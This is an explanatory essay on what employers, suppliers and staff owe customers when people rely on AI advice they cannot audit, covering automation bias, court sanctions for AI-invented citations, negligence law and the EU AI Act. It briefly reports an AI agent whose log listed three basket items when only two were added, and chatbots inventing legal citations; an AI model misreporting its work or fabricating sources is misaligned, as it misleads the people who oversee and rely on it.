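# What organisations owe staff and customers when people work with AI decision support they cannot audit

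## How staff come to depend on AI advice they cannot check

AI decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, score, draft or warning for a decision that the person formally makes and usually signs. Insurers use it to sort claims, hospitals to read scans, banks to screen transactions and public agencies to rank applications. In many of these jobs, the person cannot find out how the software arrived at its advice or how often such advice is wrong. What does the organisation that installs such a system owe to the employees who work with it, and to the people whose cases they decide?

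In an invented example, a claims reviewer at a home insurer handles about sixty files a day, which leaves her seven or eight minutes for each. An AI system gives each file a recommendation (pay, refuse, or refer to an investigator) and a risk score between 0 and 100, with no reasons for either. She can accept the recommendation with one click, but to override it she must write a justification. Either way, her name goes on the letter to the claimant.

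### From one recommendation to a chain of actions

Judging one recommendation is a bounded task in which the reviewer checks whether the proposed answer to a claim fits the evidence. The work changes if the insurer brings in an AI agent, which is software that carries out a series of steps with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. The agent reads the policy, requests a plumber's report, compares the repair quote with past prices, drafts the letter and queues the payment. At some of these steps, the reviewer gets a prompt to approve. She and the agent form a human-agent team, an arrangement in which people and AI agents divide a task and a person directs, reviews or approves the agents' work.

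Approving a chain is harder because a mistake at one step may no longer be visible at the next. If the agent misreads the policy's exclusion for slow leaks, the request to the plumber, the draft letter and the refusal may all be consistent with one another but wrong. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), the approver must know the subject, keep track of the plan and the earlier steps, and anticipate the effects of the next action at each prompt, while the agent produces material faster than she can read it. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who confirm prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they confirm.

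*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of small experiments that show how people can miss an AI agent's mistakes. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with AI agents, supervised an agent that worked in a web browser. When the task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, person and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. When the task was to order a pizza, they failed in one of nine. In that failure, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the basket, but the basket held only two.

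The researchers then tried other ways to display the agent's work. Their final design, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped another twelve people find errors faster. It did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they reported higher confidence that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Groups of twelve are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, and the failure rates are weak evidence about insurers. But the problem is general, because a log only describes the work, and a reviewer who has read it still has to inspect the work itself.

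### Why the operator cannot audit the system

The reviewer is an operator, the member of staff who uses the system's output to make decisions or who approves its actions. (The EU AI Act uses "operator" more widely, to include suppliers, importers and distributors among others.) Auditing a system means examining how it produces its outputs and how often they are wrong. Secrecy, the nature of the model and the conditions of the job can each prevent this, and each has a different remedy.

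*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), a law article, examines the two usual justifications companies give for choosing to keep their systems secret. They say that disclosure would give away trade secrets, or that people who knew the criteria would game them, as a claimant might word a claim to keep the risk score low. Both concerns are sometimes valid, but they can also shield a badly designed or biased system from scrutiny, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that regulators should not take them at face value. In their view, a company can reveal its system's pattern of errors without exposing trade secrets or helping people game the system, and can ordinarily reveal the characteristics of its training data as well. Organisations that use a system built by another company may also keep it secret. For example, an insurer worried about fraud might hide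 how the risk score works from its own reviewers.

Other systems would stay opaque even if everyone involved were open about them. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand its parts but there are far too many to work through, or when the developer retrains it before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. It is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, can understand it. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems built by machine learning on large datasets are opaque in both ways in core respects, whereas a program that follows hand-written rules is generally transparent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review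 with contributions from over 100 experts, broadly supports this for general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, or give robust, quantified assurances that it will not behave harmfully.

Cofone and Strandburg nevertheless call technical opacity overstated, though they disagree with Wood and Rebera less than it seems. Wood and Rebera are concerned with how a given input becomes a given output, while Cofone and Strandburg are concerned with what a company can disclose about a system, including its error rates. An audit covers both. Somebody can still count the mistakes of a model that nobody can explain, so its opacity is a poor reason for telling the reviewer nothing about it.

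A heavy workload can make it hard for staff to question AI advice. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a field study in a large American hospital, where radiologists in three departments used AI tools to assess lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age. In all three, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologist less certain than before. Only the lung cancer group consistently worked the results into their diagnoses. They questioned each result and related it to what they already knew, which took considerable effort from people who already had too much to do. Radiologists in the other departments regularly ignored the tool or accepted its output without much reflection.

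Under time pressure, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, similarly put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the output. More disclosure alone would not fix this. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that people with limited time may understand no more even when they can see all the data and logic. The reviewer also lacks the data to judge how often the system is wrong. She would need to know how a large number of closed claims turned out, including those where she agreed with the system and nobody looked again, and she cannot learn this from a single file, however carefully she reviews it.

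### When one output can still be checked

An operator who cannot audit a system can often still check one of its outputs. Wood and Rebera give the example of security staff whose opaque image-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A member of staff looks at the footage, sees no weapon and takes no further action. They don't know why the system made the mistake, but they don't need to know for that decision. A claims reviewer is in the same position when the system recommends refusing a claim for a burst pipe, but the policy was plainly in force on the day the pipe burst.

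Some recommendations have no such fact behind them. If the system proposes a settlement of half the cost of a kitchen floor whose age nobody recorded, reasonable adjusters would differ, and no document in the file settles the matter. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, study this situation for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They argue that a model's stated confidence is a weak guide, because a model can express high confidence and then reverse its recommendation when someone asks again or rephrases the question. They propose testing the recommendation's stability instead, by repeating the question, reordering the options, making the circumstances narrower and broader, and recording where the answer changes. Across 100 everyday and professional choices, recommendations that passed more of these tests tended to be ones on which independent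 human judges agreed. Passing is useful evidence that a recommendation is well supported, though a model with a consistent bias could pass every test. The insurer or the company that built the system should run these tests, since the reviewer has only seven minutes.

A model may also rely on a real pattern that the operator cannot see. For example, a model trained on a very large number of past claims may detect a combination of timing, amount and postcode that is associated with fraud but that no adjuster has noticed. A reviewer may then open a claim with a score of 91 and find nothing odd in the file. Her review adds nothing if she follows every score she cannot explain, but if she overrides them all, she loses the benefit of any real patterns the model has found that she has missed.

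### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance means acting on a system's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical studies, distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer with a low opinion of the system may still follow it all day because she has no time to write justifications. Over-reliance means following advice when the person would have decided better alone, and experimenters usually count it as acceptance of incorrect advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires an ability to tell the two apart. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system therefore gets good results without relying on it appropriately, which is one reason researchers still disagree about how to measure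 appropriate reliance.

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Bengio and colleagues define it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice. For example, an insurance reviewer might refuse a claim that the policy covers because the system recommended refusal. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The reviewer might pay the same plumber's invoice twice because it appeared in two claims and the system recommended paying both. Telling her to take special care over recommended refusals would not help her catch the duplicate invoice.

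Bengio and colleagues cite evidence for this pair of errors from non-AI automation in aviation and task monitoring. For AI itself, they cite studies of assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The insurer's software in the example also makes corrections take extra effort. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a rate of deference from one experiment cannot be applied directly to another workplace.

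Accepting wrong advice sometimes seems to reflect a deliberate choice to save effort rather than bias or misplaced trust. People in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One explained that without AI tools they would fall behind others who used them. Other participants noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking; one realised this when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

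Dependence can also grow with use. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is only one study, and they say research on the wider effects on critical thinking is still at an early stage. If something similar happens in claims work, using the system weakens the independent judgement that the reviewer is there to provide.

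### Who controls what

The operator controls the last step, and within her seven minutes she can look at the file and override the system. The deploying organisation (the "deployer" in the EU AI Act) uses the system under its own authority and controls nearly everything around that step. It picks the system, sets the caseload, and decides what appears on the operator's screen, how difficult it is to override, and what happens to operators who override often. The supplier (the Act's "provider") develops the system or sells it under its own name. It controls the design, the training data, the testing before sale, and most of what anyone else learns about them. The affected person, here the claimant, controls little beyond what evidence they send in and whether they complain, and may not know that an AI system was involved.

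The reviewer cannot remove any of the obstacles to an audit herself. The supplier could relax its secrecy, and the insurer could give her more time and show her how past claims turned out, but nobody can at present make a large neural network fully intelligible. Even so, the burden of human oversight (assigning people to monitor a system and to correct, override or stop it) now falls almost entirely on users, Mitchell and colleagues argue. Users are urged in guidelines and on-screen notices to double-check the output, but they have almost no means of doing so.

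There are four main views of who should bear the duty. Some argue that the person who decides remains responsible, since she had the power to override the advice and put her name to the refusal. Others place the main duty on the employer, which must give staff the time, information and real authority to disagree before it can hold them responsible for their judgement. A third group wants the supplier to carry more of the duty, because it made the choices that nobody downstream can inspect. The most sceptical argue that human review cannot be the safeguard, because people defer too readily to automated advice, so organisations must protect claimants by some other means.

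## The view that the person who decides remains responsible

The first view holds that the claims reviewer is responsible for a wrongful refusal because she made the decision, whatever the software recommended. The insurer gave her the power to pay or refuse. She has the file open and may notice something the system did not take into account, such as a neighbour's letter about the burst pipe. She is also the last person who can stop a mistake before it reaches the claimant. A manager who checks error rates once a month may improve the system, but cannot prevent this refusal. People who hold this view can also blame the insurer and the supplier, because they think several people can each be fully responsible for one mistake.

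People who hold this view also worry that if responsibility moves elsewhere, people will expect someone else to check and may not check themselves. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes such a case at an American law firm with about 440 lawyers. A partner used ChatGPT to write part of a court brief and included a decision that did not exist. She told the court she had known that other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer on the case said he did not regard looking up the cited decisions as part of his final review. The other side eventually found fourteen places where the cited decisions did not support what the firm had written. In December 2025, an Illinois court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and an individual lawyer to pay $10,000.

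Several of the firm's lawyers, including the one who drafted the passage, had published articles about the dangers of unverified AI output, so ignorance does not explain this failure. If everyone who signs a document must check it, whoever else has checked it, nobody can rely on a check that a colleague never made.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

American medical regulators have explicitly adopted this view. The Federation of State Medical Boards makes recommendations to the state boards that license and discipline doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds that the physician is "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI, and that boards should hold the physician accountable for any harm. It also recommends that boards increase their scrutiny as a tool takes on more of what a doctor does.

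Doctors who follow an AI recommendation should be prepared to explain why. If they simply carry it out, they may fall short of the standard of care (what the profession expects of a competent doctor), even if the patient recovers. Doctors who depart from the recommendation should record their reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. The insurer in the example requires less, because its reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click and has to justify only an override.

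The Federation applies the duty even to models too complex for humans to understand. It does not want boards to prohibit these models, because they may still benefit patients. Doctors who use one need not explain its workings step by step, but they should offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it arrived at its output and explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. A doctor can often justify a treatment from the patient's symptoms and test results, but interpreting the model is much harder. If Wood and Rebera are right that even developers cannot understand how such systems turn an input into an output, the doctor can offer only a plausible guess, which the board has no way to check.

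The policy is now under review. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) announced a workgroup that will draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards, focusing particularly on AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. These tools are a problem for the view that the person who decides remains responsible. If no doctor looks at the case, there is no final decision-maker to hold responsible, and the boards have authority only over the doctors they license.

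### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have taken a similar view of lawyers who rely on chatbots for legal research. A chatbot can cite a convincing but nonexistent court decision, or attribute an invented quotation to a real one. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers in American federal courts to make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law before signing a filing.

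National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* reports how a federal judge in Kansas applied the rule in a patent case. An experienced lawyer, under stress in his personal life, used ChatGPT for the first time to prepare a filing. He meant to check the citations but never did. Five lawyers signed the documents, and none of them verified that the cited decisions existed and supported the argument. The judge fined the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $5,000, withdrew his permission to appear in that court, and told him to report himself to his licensing authorities. His partners, who had signed without reading the filing, had to pay $3,000 each, and a local lawyer who had looked it over briefly before filing it had to pay $1,000. The judge held that the duty is non-delegable, so lawyers who sign cannot discharge it by trusting a colleague.

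The English High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) concerned similar failures. In one of the two cases, the lawyers for a man who had applied to his local council as homeless cited five invented decisions. The judges, quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*, said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments, before using them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else, just as it applies to those who rely on a trainee's work. The court decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025).

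These decisions are good evidence of what courts expect, but they concern an unusually easy kind of check. A lawyer can find out that a cited decision does not exist by searching a public database, without knowing anything about how ChatGPT works. The claims reviewer can similarly confirm that a policy was in force on the day a pipe burst, but she can't look up whether a fraud score of 91 is correct. The principle that people must check what they can therefore leaves open what she owes the claimant when she cannot check the score.

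Personal responsibility has not stopped invented citations either. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected 1,600 examples of court documents with AI hallucinations from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States. British immigration judges saw a considerable increase in invented authorities in the second half of 2025, after the press widely reported the Ayinde judgment. Invented citations could increase even if sanctions make lawyers more careful, because more lawyers may be using AI. Nobody knows how many filings contained AI research that a lawyer had checked properly.

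### What the professions require of those in charge

The same professions place duties on the people who run firms. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised that managing lawyers must set clear policies on the use of generative AI, and that supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and other staff they supervise meet their professional obligations when using it. The Ayinde judges called for "practical and effective measures" from heads of chambers (the leaders of groups of barristers) and managing partners. They said that guidance alone was not enough, and that in future cases of this kind the court would ask whether those leaders had met their responsibilities.

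The Upper Tribunal was stricter still on supervisors in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). In one of the two cases, a solicitor had signed a claim whose grounds cited authorities the judge could not find. The tribunal said that supervisors who fail to catch false citations in a junior's work are likely to be more culpable than lawyers who fail to catch them in their own. In a passage quoted in Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, the judges wrote that it made no difference whether a "hapless trainee" or ChatGPT had inserted the errors. They referred the solicitor to his regulator.

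A federal court in Alabama sanctioned a firm as well as its lawyer in Rivera v. Triad Properties, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026). The judge was concerned that the firm appeared to lack internal controls over AI that it paid for and encouraged its lawyers to use. The firm had not explained how it enforced any policy on responsible use. The court publicly reprimanded the lawyer and the firm, disqualified both from the case, and ordered them to pay $35,603.90 jointly and the firm to pay a further $11,453 alone. The firm could not avoid sanctions by saying it had not known what the lawyer was doing. However, he had also lied to the court repeatedly, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a firm whose employee made an honest mistake.

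In medicine, the Federation recommends that hospitals, insurers and others who choose AI tools for doctors teach the doctors about the tools, give them access to reports on each tool's performance, and regularly review whether the tools work. This would give doctors some of the information that the claims reviewer lacks. But state medical boards do not regulate these organisations, so a board that adopts the policy can discipline a doctor who follows AI advice without a good reason, but not a hospital that never showed the doctor a performance report.

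Seniority also matters when these rules are applied to other workplaces. In the legal cases, the people who signed included partners and supervisors, who could assign more staff to a task or change how the firm worked. Their juniors sometimes had less control over the result. In a Louisiana case reported by The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft, but the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. At the insurer, the employee who signs is near the bottom of the hierarchy, and the managers who chose the system never sign a refusal letter. A rule that makes the last person responsible would therefore burden someone with much less power than a law partner to prevent the error.

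### Whether an employee can decline the tool

The main objection to this view is that people can have a duty to check a decision only if they have the means to check it. The reviewer has seven minutes, a score without reasons and no record of how often the system is wrong. If a mistaken refusal looks consistent with everything in the file, she has no way to detect the error and cannot fairly be blamed for missing it.

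Defenders reply that professionals who cannot check a tool's output should not use the tool. Under the Federation's policy, a doctor who "chooses to use AI" accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A Pennsylvania federal judge reasoned similarly in Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026). A lawyer who had filed erroneous citations, at least one of them invented, said he had rushed because he believed his time to object was running out. The judge answered that the court would readily have granted an extension if he had asked for one. The lawyer had by then paid more than $73,000 in sanctions.

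This is a good reply to that lawyer. He chose how to do his research, he could have read the decisions himself, and a court was willing to give him more time. The reviewer's position is different because the insurer chose the system and set her caseload. She can reject a recommendation, but she cannot remove the score from her screen or decide to handle thirty files a day instead of sixty. If she ignores the system, she may be breaking another rule. Under the Federation's policy, for example, doctors may not ignore a result once a tool has produced it, and must document how they used it. When a hospital builds the tool into its record system, the result may appear before the doctor has decided whether to use the tool.

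Declining also requires people to know that they are using AI. In the Upper Tribunal's other case, an immigration adviser could not explain how an invented decision had entered his grounds of appeal. His best guess was that he had clicked on the "AI Mode" of a Google search without realising it. The judges tried Google's AI and found that it named different panels of judges for the same fictitious decision, depending on how they phrased the question. They still thought he should have checked the citation wherever it came from, and he agreed. The personal duty works well here because looking up the citation would have exposed the mistake, even though he didn't know where the citation came from.

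There is little direct evidence of what happens to staff who refuse to use an AI system, but a few cases show how courts and employers treat subordinates after something goes wrong. The Kansas judge did not sanction the junior lawyer on the case, who had read and lightly edited the filing but had no instructions to check the citations. The judge reasoned that the junior lawyer supervised nobody and that the lawyers above him had put him in a difficult position. This exception is sensible, but it depended on one judge's view of the circumstances. In another case, a foreign lawyer registered in England told a disciplinary tribunal that he was used to being supervised and had not known about false AI citations. The tribunal struck him off the register for repeatedly failing to verify what he submitted, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case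 citations*.

Outside the licensed professions, employees may have less protection. In *Who is responsible for AI mistakes?*, an article from an Australian law firm, Brightmore (2026) writes that employees who pass on false AI output will probably be held responsible for not checking it. An employer that is liable to the customer for an employee's mistake may still discipline or dismiss the employee. Brightmore cites a press report about a programmer with little experience of AI who used it to meet a deadline and lost his job when the code failed, although a senior manager had merged it. One press report cannot establish how common this is, but it illustrates how an employer can treat a worker as the person who decided even when somebody more senior acted last.

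A licence gives an employee some leverage. A hospital doctor told to follow a system without question can answer that doing so may breach the standard of care and put the licence at risk. The claims reviewer may have no professional code to cite, but she can still be responsible for what is within her power, which includes reading the file, correcting errors she can find in the documents, and telling her manager when she has no basis for judging a score. She could also decline to decide a claim on an unexplained score, but only if the insurer let her mark the file as unverified and pass it to a colleague with more time.

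## The view that the employer must make sound judgement possible

The insurer decides whether the claims reviewer can decline to judge a file when she has no basis for a decision. It also controls most of her other working conditions, including her caseload and how much effort it takes to override the system. Because of this control, people who hold the second view think the insurer owes her conditions in which a careful person could decide well, and that it cannot fairly blame her for a bad decision until it has provided them.

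Supporters of this view can still hold the reviewer responsible, much as a medical board would, if she has the time, information and authority to catch a mistake and lets it through anyway. But they doubt that a rule aimed only at the person who signs will prevent many mistakes. Suppose the insurer raises the caseload from sixty files to eighty. It saves on wages, while the reviewer now has less than six minutes for each file, and her name is still on the letters. She has a strong reason to object but cannot change the caseload, and the insurer, which can, has little reason to unless wrongful refusals cost it something.

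An employer's control has limits. A small broker that rents a finished product may be unable to change its screen or find out its error rate, which is partly why some people want the supplier to take on more of the duty. But the broker still sets its own caseload and decides whether to use the product.

### Negligence and the price of precautions

In the law of negligence, a person or company that owes others a duty of care must compensate them for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, asks what reasonable care means when people oversee AI. The article uses a formula named after Learned Hand, an American judge who set it out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

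B < P × L

where B is the burden (roughly, the cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Htin thinks the formula fails for opaque AI because nobody can determine B. Suppose a hospital buys a tool to find tumours that doctors would miss. The tool may respond to correlations between pixels that humans cannot see, so a doctor cannot verify its findings, however much the hospital spends. B then "effectively approaches infinity", and the formula either yields no result or implies that nobody was negligent. Courts may instead infer from the accident that somebody must have neglected a precaution, but a hospital cannot use that inference to work out in advance what it must do.

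The difficulty shrinks if B always refers to a particular precaution. The doctor may be unable to verify the tool's output, but the hospital could, at ordinary cost, have a second doctor read a sample of scans without the tool or follow up patients whom the tool had cleared. On this reading, the formula gives good reason to ask what the hospital did, and no reason to blame the doctor for failing to do the impossible.

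Htin proposes to replace the undefined burden with steps that a court can verify. An organisation deploying a high-risk system would be negligent if it put a person in charge without designing the work around what people can do. In some jobs, operators would have to form their own view first. A judge, for example, would enter reasons for a sentence before seeing the system's risk score, and the software would prompt the judge to reconcile the two if they diverged. A lending system would have to flag cases unlike those in its training data and show which data it was giving most weight. Staff would practise for failures as well as normal use. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots failed for several minutes to monitor the engine instruments after the automatic throttle malfunctioned.

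Some invented figures show how the formula applies to the insurer. The precaution is to give the reviewer twenty minutes instead of seven for each claim that the system recommends refusing. At £30 an hour, the extra thirteen minutes cost £6,500 over 1,000 such claims. Suppose the system is wrong about thirty of them, and the reviewer catches ten of these mistakes with seven minutes per claim but eighteen with twenty minutes. The extra time then prevents eight wrongful refusals. If each would have cost a claimant £3,000, the extra time avoids £24,000 of harm. This is more than the £6,500 cost, so under the formula the insurer is negligent if it does not provide the time.

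Now suppose that most of the mistakes leave no trace in the file, so the extra time prevents only one. It then avoids £3,000 of harm at a cost of £6,500, and the insurer is not negligent for withholding it. With these figures, the extra time has to prevent at least three wrongful refusals per thousand claims to be worth its cost. The result depends on how far the precaution reduces the probability of harm, which a court cannot infer just because harm occurred. Htin writes that if a deployer skips the design steps to save money and harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident", but this is true only if there is evidence that those steps would have prevented the harm.

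That evidence is scarce, and usually only the insurer could collect it. It could do so fairly cheaply, for instance by having experienced staff re-examine a few hundred refusals a year with no time limit. The formula may therefore be most useful as an argument for counting mistakes, since an insurer that never counts them can't know which other precautions are worth the money. Htin would also require organisations that deploy AI to report its serious failures, and even near misses, to a central database that courts and insurers could use to estimate P.

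The formula undervalues some losses. Refusing a £150 claim may do serious harm to somebody with no savings, but a calculation in pounds would justify very little checking. Htin acknowledges that scholars have proposed non-economic tests of negligence, but chooses this one because it turns a vague corporate duty into decisions about resources. Some of the proposed steps also need testing before a court makes them compulsory. A law requiring better on-screen explanations, for example, might improve accuracy as little as the redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

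The United States has a narrower rule of this kind for railways. According to Htin, the Federal Railroad Administration's regulations on train control systems require training in the limitations of the automation, to prevent over-reliance. An inspector can fairly easily check whether a railway's course covers those limitations, but this does not establish whether the course changes what people do at work.

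### When an employer pays for its staff's mistakes

Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer must already compensate people for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If a hospital's radiologist carelessly misses a tumour, the patient can claim against the hospital without proving that its managers were careless. An employer is also liable for its own negligence, for example if it gives staff no training or sets up a dangerous way of working.

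Vicarious liability leaves part of the problem unsolved, because it requires the hospital to compensate a patient only if an employee committed a wrong. If the AI tool missed the tumour and no reasonable radiologist would have seen it, the radiologist was not negligent, so the hospital is not vicariously liable. The more the law excuses operators who could not have known better, the more patients depend on proving that the employer itself was negligent. They would have to show what the hospital should have done differently, and a list of duties like Htin's would help them most with this.

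Insurance claimants have a simpler remedy, because they have a contract. An insurer that refuses a valid claim has broken its promise to pay, whether the mistake came from the reviewer, the software or both, and the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. That gives insurers some reason to prevent wrongful refusals, but a weak one if few claimants dispute them, since the insurer then keeps most of the money it should have paid.

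None of this protects the reviewer. In Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage (1957), Britain's highest court allowed an employer's insurer to recover from a lorry driver the damages it had paid to a man he had injured. British insurers later agreed among themselves to give up nearly all such claims. But the employer can still discipline or dismiss the employee, which tort law was not designed to prevent.

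### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes parts of this view law, with duties that apply before any accident happens. The strictest duties apply to systems classified as high-risk. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits, and certain systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement does not affect the classification, so an employer cannot change it by having a person sign every decision.

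The reviewer may not benefit, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention home insurance claims. A bank's loan officer would therefore have more protection than she does, although their jobs are much alike.

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 14*, suppliers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest demand, because the claims reviewer could know all about automation bias and still follow too many recommendations when she has sixty files to finish. Only her employer can reduce that caseload, though the supplier can put a warning on her screen.

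Article 26 therefore matters more to employers. It requires deploying organisations to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Authority is the easiest of these to test. A loan officer who needs a manager's permission for every override does not have it, and one who can override the system but loses a bonus each time arguably doesn't either. The Article does not define "support", which could cover time, access to colleagues and information about past errors.

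Under the next paragraph, Article 26(3), the duties on instructions and oversight do not affect the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" to carry out the oversight measures that the supplier has indicated. Some compliance guides misreport this as a ban on hindering the people who carry out oversight. An employer could cite this freedom to defend a heavy caseload. A loan officer could answer that the freedom concerns how to provide oversight, and that a bank which leaves no time for oversight has not provided any. The loan officer has the better reading, since the paragraph ties the freedom to carrying out oversight. But the Article sets no minimum time per file, so a regulator would have to argue each case.

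Deploying organisations must also monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them. All deploying organisations must keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. The logs could show how often staff override the system, but Article 26 gives the loan officer no right to see them.

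Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell workers' representatives and "the affected workers" that those workers will be "subject to the use" of it. This clearly covers warehouse staff whose shifts the software allocates, but it is less clear whether it covers a loan officer who uses the software to assess other people. The case for notice is much stronger if the same software also records how fast the loan officer works and how often they disagree with it. Where notice is required, the employer only has to inform workers, not consult them.

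### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before most of these duties had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, and weakened the general duty to train staff.

That duty is in Article 4, which has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers AI systems of every kind, including the home insurer's. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the original version beside the new one. The original required suppliers and deploying organisations to do their best to bring staff who work with AI up to "a sufficient level of AI literacy", meaning the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. The new version requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy",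 and adds that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

The practical loss may be small, because the old duty was already qualified and nobody had defined a sufficient level. An employer that does nothing breaches both versions, and both require it to consider what its staff already know and whom the system will affect. But the new wording weakens one argument against employers. Under the old wording, a reviewer's failure to understand a risk score was evidence that the insurer had fallen short, whereas the insurer can now answer that it offered a course. For high-risk systems, Article 26 still requires the people who carry out oversight to have the necessary competence and training, so an employer would be mistaken to rely on the new Article 4 alone.

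The delays matter more. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the amended Article 113, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that several countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. The Act will therefore not require employers to provide the conditions for sound judgement to a benefits official until December 2027, or to a radiologist whose tool counts as a medical device until August 2028.

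Some staff may wait much longer. The Act will not cover a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before these dates unless its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, once one unit has been lawfully sold, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in 2029 and owe its loan officers nothing under Article 26, if the supplier sold the first copy in 2027 and has not changed the design. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The exemption may matter less for machine-learning systems that suppliers often retrain, but the amended text does not explain when retraining counts as a significant change.

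The amendments also let the Commission limit Article 14 for high-risk systems in certain regulated products, where other EU law protects people at least as well. This power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital would still have to provide competent overseers even if the supplier's design duties came from medical device law instead.

### Consultation and protection for staff who override

Trade unions and their supporters argue that, besides receiving training and support, staff should help decide how the system is introduced into their work, and that nobody should suffer for disagreeing with it. The reviewer knows things about the job that the managers who bought the system may not, such as which kinds of claim take longest to check. She may keep quiet about a bad system, or follow it against her own judgement, if she thinks that overriding it counts against her.

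The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further in this direction than the AI Act. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise work through an app. Most of it protects the drivers and couriers whom the software manages, but Article 10 also protects the people who oversee the software, such as an employee who reviews an automated recommendation to suspend a courier's account. The company must give these people the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They must also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they do this work.

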